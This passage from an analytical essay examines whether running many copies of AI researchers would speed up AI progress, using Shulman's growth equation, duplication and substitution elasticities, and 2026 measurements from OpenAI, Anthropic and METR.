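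The main model therefore contains copying but no input feedback. The machines work in the economy at large, and their number has no effect on how fast technology improves. Growth rises to a new rate and stays there. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the same point for current hardware. A dollar's worth of machine-learning chips performs about 2 × 10^18 operations a year and a human brain performs about 3 × 10^22, so hardware to match one brain would cost around $15,000. A workforce that cheap could expand very quickly even without better technology. The review also argues that delays of a few years in building the machines would lower the predicted growth rate only slightly, so Hanson's assumption of instant capital is less of a problem.

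A mailing-list reader questioned a different assumption, that the machine population could grow as fast as demand. He wrote that minds might object to living among thousands of copies of themselves, and that politics might stop the process. Hanson (1998) replied that political intervention might well come, but that one should first work out what would happen without it. He also cited his extrapolation of economic history, which gave a median date of around 2025 for when the economy would start doubling every one or two years. That date has passed without this happening, though he had warned that the estimate was very uncertain.

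### Two conclusions from the same emulations

On 22 November 2008, Hanson posted the scenario "Emulations Go Foom", later reprinted in his debate volume with Yudkowsky. "Foom" was the debaters' word for a sudden, runaway improvement in AI. In the scenario, dozens of groups would try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. When one group succeeded, its nearest rival would probably be no more than about a year behind.

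The leading group would then try to simplify its emulation to make it cheaper, while checking that the emulated person stayed sane. Hanson expected efficiency to improve fairly easily by several factors of ten, after which further gains would be hard to find. Owners would assign their fastest emulations to priority projects, including better emulations and better computer chips. He thus accepted that copies would do research on their own successors. He also expected the world economy to speed up soon and then settle at a new, faster growth rate, with the gains spread across many firms.

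Yudkowsky at first wanted to answer that emulations were not self-improvement, since they were only people running on silicon. He changed his mind because of the efficiency gains. He argued that anyone who understood emulations well enough to run them a thousand times more cheaply without driving them mad could also make them more intelligent.

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, replied to Hanson the same day and kept the emulations at human level. Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) starts from the moment when running an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than hiring a human one. The emulation project already employs people who know its design, and it can now copy them. It can run one copy at high speed until that copy has mastered an unfamiliar field, then duplicate it many times. The supply of computers, rather than of experts, then limits the project.

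Shulman thought a government could give the project a large part of a nation's server farms, enough to run many millions of emulations. A private project might pay for hardware by selling books, music and games its emulations had made. James Miller, an economist who also contributed to the debate, estimated that $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours.

Hanson called the argument a "basic economic confusion". Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10,000 a year to run and a comparable person earns $100,000. If Shulman's project could rent the emulation out for $100,000, using it for research would mean giving up that income, so the research would cost more than the $10,000 running cost suggests. Yudkowsky answered that the leading project would get its researchers wholesale while others paid retail, and that this advantage would snowball. Hanson replied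 that if buying from oneself were such an advantage, firms would join into large conglomerates, but conglomerates usually do worse than separate companies.

His accounting works for one emulation but less well for a million. A million extra engineers would drive down their own rental price, so the project would give up much less than $100,000 by keeping the last one instead of renting it out. Shulman added that selling emulations would expose the design to copying and destroy the project's monopoly. The argument about rent concerns which project gets ahead, but if engineers cost $10,000 a year to run, somebody can do far more research than before, whoever owns them.

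### Shulman's equation

Shulman described the feedback with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. The hardware, h, stays fixed in the short run. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on how much knowledge has accumulated. The number of researchers at work is h times e, so

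ds/dt = h · e(s)

He left the form of e(s) open, and a reader of the post asked for someone to explain the argument in equations. The simplest choice is a power law, e(s) = k · s^r, in which k is a constant and each doubling of accumulated research gives r doublings of efficiency. This is the law of idea production again, with λ set to 1 and r equal to 1/β. Dividing both sides by s gives the growth rate of knowledge:

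(ds/dt) / s = h · k · s^(r−1)

If r is below 1, the right-hand side shrinks as knowledge accumulates, and growth slows. At r = 1 it stays constant, and knowledge grows exponentially. Above 1, more knowledge means faster growth. Writing s₀ for the starting stock and g₀ for the starting growth rate, the full solution is

s(t) = s₀ · [1 + (1 − r) · g₀ · t]^(1/(1−r)), for r other than 1

s(t) = s₀ · exp(g₀ · t), for r = 1

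For r above 1, the bracket falls to zero at t = 1/((r − 1) · g₀), and knowledge becomes infinite. In reality, physical limits on efficiency would constrain growth before then.

Shulman claimed that the amount of hardware determines the outcome. With too little, self-improvement would "slow to a crawl", and with ten times as much there would be an "immediate explosion". One can test this claim on a project whose staff initially adds 10% a year to the stock of knowledge. The table shows how long each successive doubling of efficiency takes.

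| r | Hardware | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Starting amount | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
| 0.5 | Ten times as much | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 1 | Starting amount | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1 | Ten times as much | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 | Starting amount | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 | Ten times as much | 3.5 months | 2.5 months | 1.8 months |

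Ten times the hardware divides every waiting time by ten, but at r = 0.5 each doubling still takes twice as long as the one before. Whether progress accelerates depends on the return r, which later researchers have tried to estimate for AI software. More hardware h only makes everything happen sooner. This holds for any e(s) that depends on knowledge alone, because a project with more hardware still passes through the same levels of efficiency in the same order. Solomonoff's spending R similarly changed the date of the infinity without preventing it.

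So no choice of e(s) makes the claim strictly true, but some make it true in practice. Suppose efficiency hardly improves over a long stretch of research and then improves rapidly. A project that needs a century to get through that stretch will run out of money or patience, while one with ten times the hardware will get through it in a decade and reach the rapid improvement.

The claim would hold strictly if efficiency depended on h as well as on s, for example because some improvements only work in very large systems. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes a physical process with this property, though he says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. In the first nuclear reactor, the reaction grew or died out depending on whether each neutron produced slightly more or slightly less than one further neutron on average. Adding uranium bricks raised this average,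 because neutrons had more chances to hit an atom before escaping, so the reactor's size determined whether the reaction grew. Shulman's equation has nothing that corresponds to the escaping neutrons.

If knowledge went out of date, the amount of hardware could determine whether a project grows or declines. For example, if r = 2 and the staff adds 10% a year to the stock of knowledge while 20% becomes obsolete, the stock shrinks and the project declines. With ten times the hardware, the staff at first adds 100% a year, far more than is lost, and growth takes off. Software knowledge may not decay this fast, since a project can keep its records and its copies.

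Shulman's practical conclusion is stronger than his mathematics, because he had much more than a tenfold increase in mind. His project goes from thousands of people to many millions of emulations. In the unfavourable case of r = 0.5, multiplying the research staff by a thousand raises efficiency 51-fold in the first year and only doubles it in the second. Although progress keeps slowing, the first year brings more than five doublings, whereas the original staff would have needed 20 years for one.

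### Yudkowsky on returns to population

That calculation treats a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years. Shulman's equation does the same, since it adds up researcher-years regardless of how many people worked at once. Yudkowsky, who expected a faster takeoff than Hanson did, doubted this for human researchers, writing that human science "scales ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists". He thought an extra decade was worth much more than extra staff. As he saw it, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously.

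How far this counts against copying depends on the cause. If each discovery depends on an earlier one, a million copies would still have to wait for the earlier one. Yudkowsky thought the institutions of human science were a likelier cause. Older scientists defend their theories until they retire, funders can't tell who is doing good work, and an organisation may let only a few people have influence. AI researchers might not have these problems, and they could also share what they know more fully than people can by talking. He admitted that the sociology of science was not his field.

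He also drew on Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the world. He noted that the world team had to debate each move, whereas AI systems could have copied the best player's skill to every member. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions during the game, which weakens the game as evidence about large groups. Solomonoff, by contrast, had suggested in an afterthought to his essay that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times the science, because its parts could communicate so well.

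None of this measures how much parallel work overlaps. Rising difficulty, which Yudkowsky himself lists as the most charitable explanation, would produce the same pattern even if no two scientists repeated each other's work. Distinguishing rising difficulty from overlap requires cases where the number of researchers changes but the difficulty of the problem doesn't.

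## Whether more copies mean more research

A laboratory that runs a million copies has a million times the research labour of one copy only if each copy adds as much as the first. The third premise of the argument from copying, that more copies give more research, fails if the copies mostly repeat one another's work or if research includes tasks that none of them can do.

### What overlap costs

The duplication exponent λ compares working at the same time with working in turn. For a staff of constant size R that works for T years, the law of idea production adds up to

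A(T)^β = A(0)^β + β · δ · R^λ · T

The technology reached after T years therefore depends on R^λ · T. A hundred researchers working for one year make as much progress as one researcher working for 100^λ years. That is 100 years if λ = 1, so nothing is lost by working in parallel, but only 10 years if λ = 0.5. Parallel work can be less productive because the lone researcher knows the result of each project before choosing the next, while the hundred all start from the same knowledge and may choose the same project. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so β doesn't explain the difference.

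The table shows how much faster research goes immediately after the workforce grows, before rising difficulty slows it down again.

| λ | 10 times the workforce | 100 times | 1,000 times | Workforce needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 | 25 | 126 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 times |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the research speedup from 10% to 5% for a firm that hires 10% more people, but from 1,000-fold to 32-fold for a workforce that grows a thousandfold. At λ = 0.5, the 25-fold yearly growth in copies that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would speed up research only fivefold.

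### Why the history of research does not settle λ

Data from decades of steady growth identify only the ratio of λ to β, because every pair of values with the same ratio fits equally well. Tadepalli notes the same problem in AI research, where the data identify λ only jointly with the other parameters.

For Moore's law, the ratio of λ to β is about 5. Both λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1 fit the record. If the number of chip researchers had suddenly risen a hundredfold, the first pair would predict progress 100 times as fast and the second only 10 times. Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1 for simplicity, so their results don't favor either prediction. The ratio is enough to calculate steady growth, and Tadepalli's conditions for self-sustaining acceleration also need only ratios of this kind. But the ratio isn't enough to predict how much research would speed up if a laboratory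 suddenly replaced thousands of people with millions of copies.

Measuring λ directly requires a workforce that changes size before the problems get harder. Even then, the result is hard to interpret. Funders hire when a field looks promising, so staff and progress can rise together even if the newcomers contribute little, which makes λ look too high. If the newcomers are less able than existing staff, λ looks too low. Extra staff also tend to arrive with extra equipment, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

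AI laboratories have all these problems at once, because their staff and their supply of chips have grown together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used more coding agents. But it also reports that the company's computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which could explain a good part of the increase.

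People close to the field lack measurements of how much productivity gains speed up progress, so they have guessed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. The post's author guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, if that means each person works five times faster. If progress scales as productivity raised to a power, the exponent is about 0.19 under Anthropic's estimate and about 0.43 under Redwood's.

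These exponents reflect everything that holds back progress when only labour increases, including waiting for experiments, so they do not measure overlap alone. One person working at five times the speed can do five people's projects in turn and learn from each, so extra workers should usually help less than extra speed. If either guess is right, the exponent for additional copies is therefore probably below one half. The two guesses differ eightfold in how much labour it takes to double progress.

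### How copies come to repeat one another

A simple model shows where λ comes from. Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas worth testing, all equally good, and each copy picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. With M ideas and N copies, the copies test about

M · (1 − e^(−N/M))

different ideas. A hundred copies test 95, so they waste little work. A thousand copies test 632. Ten thousand test nearly all 1,000 ideas, and about nine tenths of their work is repetition.

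The exponent λ therefore falls as the workforce grows. It averages about 0.8 between 100 and 1,000 copies, and about 0.2 between 1,000 and 10,000. The law of idea production treats λ as a constant, which may be accurate enough when a human workforce doubles. But even a perfect estimate of λ for laboratories with a few thousand people would be a poor guide to a laboratory with millions of copies.

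Copies of one model could do worse than random choice because they tend to pick the same ideas. If half of the thousand copies choose among the same ten ideas and the other half pick at random from the rest, together they test only about 400 ideas. Rewording the instructions may not help much if this tendency comes from training.

A shared list would prevent most of this waste. If each copy marks the idea it has taken, a thousand copies test all thousand ideas. Scientists in competing institutions can't easily do this because they often keep unfinished work secret. A company, however, controls all its copies and can assign their projects. With more than a thousand copies, the list runs out of untested ideas, and somebody has to think of new ones worth testing.

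Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems when it tries each one once. How much it would gain from more attempts depends on why it failed the other 90%.

| Chance of success on each problem | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every problem | 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% on a fifth of the problems, 0% on the rest | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% on a tenth of the problems, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

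All three models get the same score on a test that allows one attempt. Extra copies are very valuable for the first model, where failure is bad luck, and useless for the third, which can't do the work. A laboratory would have to run many attempts at the same problems to find out which kind of model it has.

### Copies compared with teams of people

Copying avoids one cause of diminishing returns in human teams. A laboratory that hires the best people first must hire weaker candidates as it grows, but every copy of an AI researcher is equally able. Some of the overlap that economists infer from human research may instead reflect this decline in talent, which would not occur with copies. Bloom and colleagues adjust for wages, but this corrects for only part of the decline.

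Copies may also find it easier to keep up with one another's work. A team of 100 has 4,950 pairs of members who might need to talk, and a team of 10,000 has about 50 million. People deal with this by dividing into departments, and much of what one department knows never reaches the others. Copies can exchange their full notes in seconds, and they need less explanation because they have the same training.

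Copies also have to spend computing time on reading, however. If each of 10,000 copies writes a daily report of 1,000 tokens and reads everyone else's, each must read about 10 million tokens a day. In the earlier example with 100,000 chips, a copy could write only about 3.5 million tokens a day. Reading takes less chip time per token than writing, but 10 million tokens is still a lot to fit into a copy's context. Large groups of copies would also need summaries and departments, and some information would be lost as a result.

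The greatest weakness of copied AI researchers is that they think alike. Suppose 101 reviewers judge whether an experiment's result is sound, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% of the time, no better than a single reviewer, if they all make the same mistakes. Human science relies on people with different training who disagree with one another. A company staffed only by duplicates of one brilliant engineer would have nobody to notice that engineer's habitual errors.

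A laboratory can make its copies differ by giving them different reading and roles, or it can mix models from several generations. Deeper differences require training more models, and each training run costs about as much as the one that copying was supposed to avoid. Some loss of variety therefore seems likely to remain, though nobody can tell how much from the way the models are built.

Shared errors do less harm when a program can check the result. If thousands of copies each rewrite part of a large codebase and existing tests cover every part, the copies can work separately, and the tests will catch most mistakes, even ones that many copies share. Fixing broken research infrastructure is similar, because the experiment then either runs or crashes. OpenAI's staff say that agents are very good at this. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with such problems saw attendance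 fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

Testing a new training method is harder to divide up in this way. Showing that it works may require an expensive experiment, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems become very good at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement. The number of useful copies would then rise quickly for part of the research, while the rest continued at about its old pace.

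### Many weak researchers and one excellent one

Tadepalli's objection about first-year students and Alec Radford concerns this remaining part. Whether enough students could do the work of one exceptional researcher depends on what the students lack.

If the copies lack only reliability, running more of them can make up for lower ability. Tadepalli cites a model by Toby Ord in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. A system that completes half of the tasks that take a human 16 hours then completes 25% of 32-hour tasks and 6% of 64-hour tasks. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory needs about 46 independent attempts at a 64-hour task, about 770 at a 128-hour task and about 3,100 at a 160-hour task. More copies can therefore complete longer tasks, but each additional 16 hours doubles the number of attempts needed, and somebody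 must recognise which attempt succeeded.

If the students lack an ability altogether, adding more of them won't make up for it. Tadepalli compares his work with a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which research resembles picking apples and AI can reach only up to a certain height. More AI pickers would clear the low branches sooner but still couldn't reach the higher apples.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into many small tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α. On the tasks AI can do, AI and human labour are interchangeable, so enough copies can always match a person. But the project needs every task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. At σ = 0 it doesn't help at all, and the project moves only as fast as its slowest task. As σ approaches 1, extra work on some tasks makes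 up for much of the shortage on others.

If the laboratory assigns its people and chips as well as possible, its research capacity is

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in researcher-equivalents on the tasks AI can do. The formula applies when there is enough AI labour for people to leave those tasks entirely. Otherwise, people keep helping with them, and capacity is L + X.

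Because σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, and the term containing X shrinks towards zero as copies become more numerous. With unlimited copies only the human term remains, which gives the ceiling:

R_max = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ = 0 and AI takes over 90% of the tasks, people can spend all their time on the remaining tenth and get through ten times as much of it, so no number of copies can raise research capacity above ten times the human level. The part of a job that one can't speed up limits how fast the whole job can go, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. The Decoder applies this law to Anthropic's code-review bottleneck.

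With higher values of σ the ceiling is much higher:

| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 1,070 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 | 1.1 million |

The figures are multiples of what the human researchers could do alone. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, from Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, and reports that other growth models use values from 0.5 to 0.67. Those values draw on estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other across the whole economy. They are a rough guide to how well a thousand extra tests can make up for a badly chosen research question. Depending on how well they can, the ceiling for 90% automation ranges from 10 to more than 1,000.

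A laboratory with a limited number of copies stays below the ceiling, and overlap reduces the gain further. The next table assumes that AI can do 90% of tasks and σ is 0.61. The speed of progress is research capacity raised to the power λ.

| AI researcher-equivalents per human researcher | Research capacity | Speed of progress at λ = 0.7 | Speed of progress at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
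| 100 | 68 | 19 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 207 | 42 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 315 | 56 | 18 |
| Unlimited | 367 | 62 | 19 |

At λ = 0.5, increasing the AI workforce from 100 to 10,000 researcher-equivalents per person only about doubles the speed. If the slowest task sets the pace, even unlimited copies make progress only about three times as fast. Multiplying a research workforce by a hundred therefore speeds up research by much less than a hundred times, but a lasting 8-fold speed-up would still be far more than a normal firm could achieve by hiring.

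Greater ability can't completely make up for a small number of AI researchers either. Research capacity never exceeds L + X, the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researcher-equivalents. A laboratory with one AI researcher-equivalent per person can therefore at most double its capacity, even if AI can do 99% of the tasks. When AI can do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work.

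### How firm the ceiling is

The ceiling rises whenever AI learns to do another task. To estimate how fast, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task below a certain length in human working time and none above it. He then looks at how METR's 96 tasks vary in length. On his central estimate, each doubling of the length a model can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Two doublings would take the automated share from 90% to about 98%, and raise the ceiling from 10 to about 60 even at σ = 0. METR found that the length models can handle doubled about every 131 days after 2023, so two doublings would take less than nine months if the trend held.

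Length may be the wrong measure for the tasks that matter most. Deciding which of five results deserves a follow-up can take an experienced researcher ten minutes, while writing the code for that follow-up takes a week. METR's tasks are mainly well-defined software and research problems, and success on them may be weak evidence of the ability to make such judgements. Cunningham and colleagues likewise mention a "lack of taste", meaning the lack of a sense of which problems and ideas are worth pursuing, as a reason why a shortage of human researchers could hold back progress. If AI systems acquire taste late, humans could keep doing a small share of the work for much longer than the trend in task length suggests.

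The ceiling could also be too low. Tadepalli's model treats an AI system that is far better than any person at choosing research directions as only a more efficient worker on that task. He acknowledges that this leaves out acceleration from superhuman research taste. Such a system might find easy discoveries that a large human staff would miss, in which case past experience with human teams would be a poor guide to its results.

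One can try to keep a single measure of research input by converting gains in ability into equivalent increases in team size, one small step at a time. Suppose that replacing a team with slightly better researchers speeds up its work by half, and that tripling the original team would do the same. Ten such improvements in ability would then speed up research about 58-fold and count as making the team 59,000 times as large. A real team of that size might not achieve a 58-fold speedup, but the figure is right for the improvements in ability as long as each one brings the same gain. Nobody can check this condition beyond the range of human talent. The method also doesn't predict how much research would speed up if a laboratory ran 59,000 times as many copies with the same ability.

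### How much of the research AI does today

Anthropic used an index of tasks to calculate that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. It published only aggregate shares, so outsiders can't examine individual tasks or use the ratings in a model like Tadepalli's.

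OpenAI observes that, as automation progresses, researchers spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If AI completely took over 90% of the original tasks, people would spend all their time on the other 10%, and an index weighted by current staff time would show no automation. Fixed weights avoid this problem but become increasingly outdated as the laboratory's work changes.

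Putting α = 0.26 into Tadepalli's formula gives a ceiling of about 1.4 times human capacity at σ = 0 and 2.2 times at σ = 0.61. Both ceilings are too high if α should cover only work that AI does entirely alone, because a person still supervised the work that Claude led. On that stricter count, α would be close to zero and the model would predict almost no gain. METR did find a gain, but most of it came from AI that assists people, which the model leaves out because it treats each task as either human or automated. The model may fit better once AI does more work alone, and the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as seeing some signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon.

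OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for each human working day. If an agent day had been worth a human day, the company would have had about four times its human research labour, enough to double the speed of research at λ = 0.5. OpenAI doesn't claim that the two were equal, and it expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures.

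Its data on success support this caution. Agents' success rate rose between January and July, but they still often needed human help with longer tasks. An automatic classifier judged the outcomes. The company left out uncertain results, so the data probably under-represent tasks without a clear answer, which are common in research.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The amount of text in every phase grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category at the start, and high-level planning remained a minimal share. The amount of text is a crude measure of how much planning the agents do, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence and the project's code thousands of lines. But the company says that people still set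 priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

METR based its estimate that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled on benchmark scores. The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of treating the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

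One can compare this with the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8-fold. If all progress depends on research labour, that speed-up would take about 2.3 times as much labour at λ = 0.7 and 3.2 times as much at λ = 0.5. But larger training runs also contribute. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for only 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that models can do. If the same share applied here, research would have had to speed up about 2.7-fold, which would take 4.2 times as much labour at λ = 0.7 and 7.5 times as much at λ = 0.5.

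All these figures are below 12. The staff may be overestimating their gains, much of the extra work may overlap or wait for experiments, or λ may be lower than 0.5. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own previous research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish largely accepted METR's assessment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also repeated METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If those contributions need an ability the models lack, running more copies will not produce them.

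Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. This would be more informative than agent hours or lines of code, because an improvement found by a thousand copies would count only once. If a laboratory's AI workforce were growing several-fold a year, its monthly figures would come closer to measuring λ for copies than decades of data on human researchers, provided the laboratory also reported changes in its staff, models and computing power.

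## Experiments as a limit that copying does not remove

Copies of an AI researcher still have to test their ideas, and most tests take chips and time. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a week, and its staff come up with 200 worth running. If its workforce becomes a hundred times as large, the staff come up with 20,000, but the laboratory can still run at most 100. Most of the new ideas wait to be tested, and the extra copies use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

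While they wait, the extra researchers can choose the week's 100 experiments more carefully, shrink them so that more fit on the chips, or work on problems that need few experiments. The value of a larger workforce depends on how far this extra thought can replace computing power.

### When labour can replace chips

The previous section used the elasticity of substitution, σ, for different tasks within research. Here it measures how easily research labour replaces experiment compute. If both inputs have equal weight, research input is

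R = [½ · L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is research labour and E is experiment compute. Both equal 1 at the start. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = √(L · E). Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

If labour increases a hundredfold and E stays fixed, the gain in research input depends on σ. At σ = 0.5 the exponent inside the brackets is −1, so R = 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98. The labour term is close to zero and the experiment term is still 0.5, so even unlimited labour can only double research input. The same hundredfold increase raises research input tenfold at σ = 1 and about thirtyfold at σ = 2.

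| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour | 100 times the labour, half the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit | 7.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit | 29 |

The last column shows what happens if the laboratory gives up half its experiment compute to run the copies. At σ = 0.5 it gains nothing from having a hundred times as many researchers, while at σ = 2 the lost compute hardly reduces the gain.

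The equal weights are a convenient assumption. If experiments had a quarter of the weight, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 4 instead of 2. The table also leaves out overlap between copies, which would slow progress further.

### How much laboratories spend on experiments

Only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went into final training runs, but that could have been peculiar to one company in one year. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since disclosed their spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Denain and Wu (2026) compared all three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

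| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. These are also shares of spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of the actual computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them.

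Not all of the rest is experiments in the sense used here, since it includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never release. Epoch AI based its OpenAI estimate on press reports of $3 billion for "training" and $1 billion for "research", the latter spread over several years, and does not know how OpenAI distinguishes the two. The total has kept growing, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025.

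Laboratories evidently find experiments worth a great deal of money, but their spending alone doesn't show why. A company might buy this much computing power because its researchers can't do without it, or because chips have become a cheap replacement for researchers.

Copies have recently begun to use a larger share of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started below 1%. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments and apparently thought the copies more valuable. But because the share started so low, the choice is weak evidence of how valuable copies are once they are plentiful.

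### Evidence from the prices of researchers and chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what laboratories buy. When one input gets cheaper, a firm that can easily use it in place of another buys much more of it. Computing power has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so the change in the amount of compute per employee should show how well one replaces the other:

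ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

K is the compute used for research, H is the number of staff, w is average pay and r is the price of compute. σ is the slope when K/H is plotted against w/r on logarithmic scales. If σ were 0, a laboratory would buy the same amount of compute per employee however cheap compute became.

The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook and do not separate researchers from other employees. Some of the pay data come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on rental prices for the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for speed.

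No company publishes its research compute over time, so Whitfill and Wu added up estimates of the computing power used to train each company's models and took a third of the total. They chose a third because The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and every year.

The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At this estimate, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would lead a laboratory to use about 380 times as much compute per employee. In the equal-weight formula, a hundredfold workforce with the same compute would multiply research input by about 35.

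Whitfill and Wu then changed what counts as an experiment. A test that was informative when the best models were small may reveal little about models a thousand times larger. If experiments must grow with the frontier (the largest models a laboratory trains), the relevant quantity is the number of near-frontier experiments the laboratory has enough compute to run. Whitfill and Wu measured this as research compute divided by training compute.

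The same purchases can then lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether compute is counted in operations or in near-frontier experiments. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper while pay stays the same, that a laboratory's largest model needs 100 times as much compute as before, and that compute per employee rises 20-fold. If we count operations, the price has fallen tenfold and the quantity per employee has risen 20-fold, so σ = log 20 / log 10, or about 1.3. If we count near-frontier experiments, each one costs ten times as much and the number per employee has fallen to a fifth, so σ = log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7. The first estimate implies that the laboratory readily buys more of an input when it gets cheaper, while the second implies that it cuts back only modestly when an input gets more expensive.

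In the actual data, the change lowers σ from 2.58 to −0.10. A negative value has no meaning in the model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

This second result depends heavily on the one-to-three ratio. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, whatever the laboratories really did. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, since research compute is training compute divided by three. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation, but this is therefore weak support for the model.

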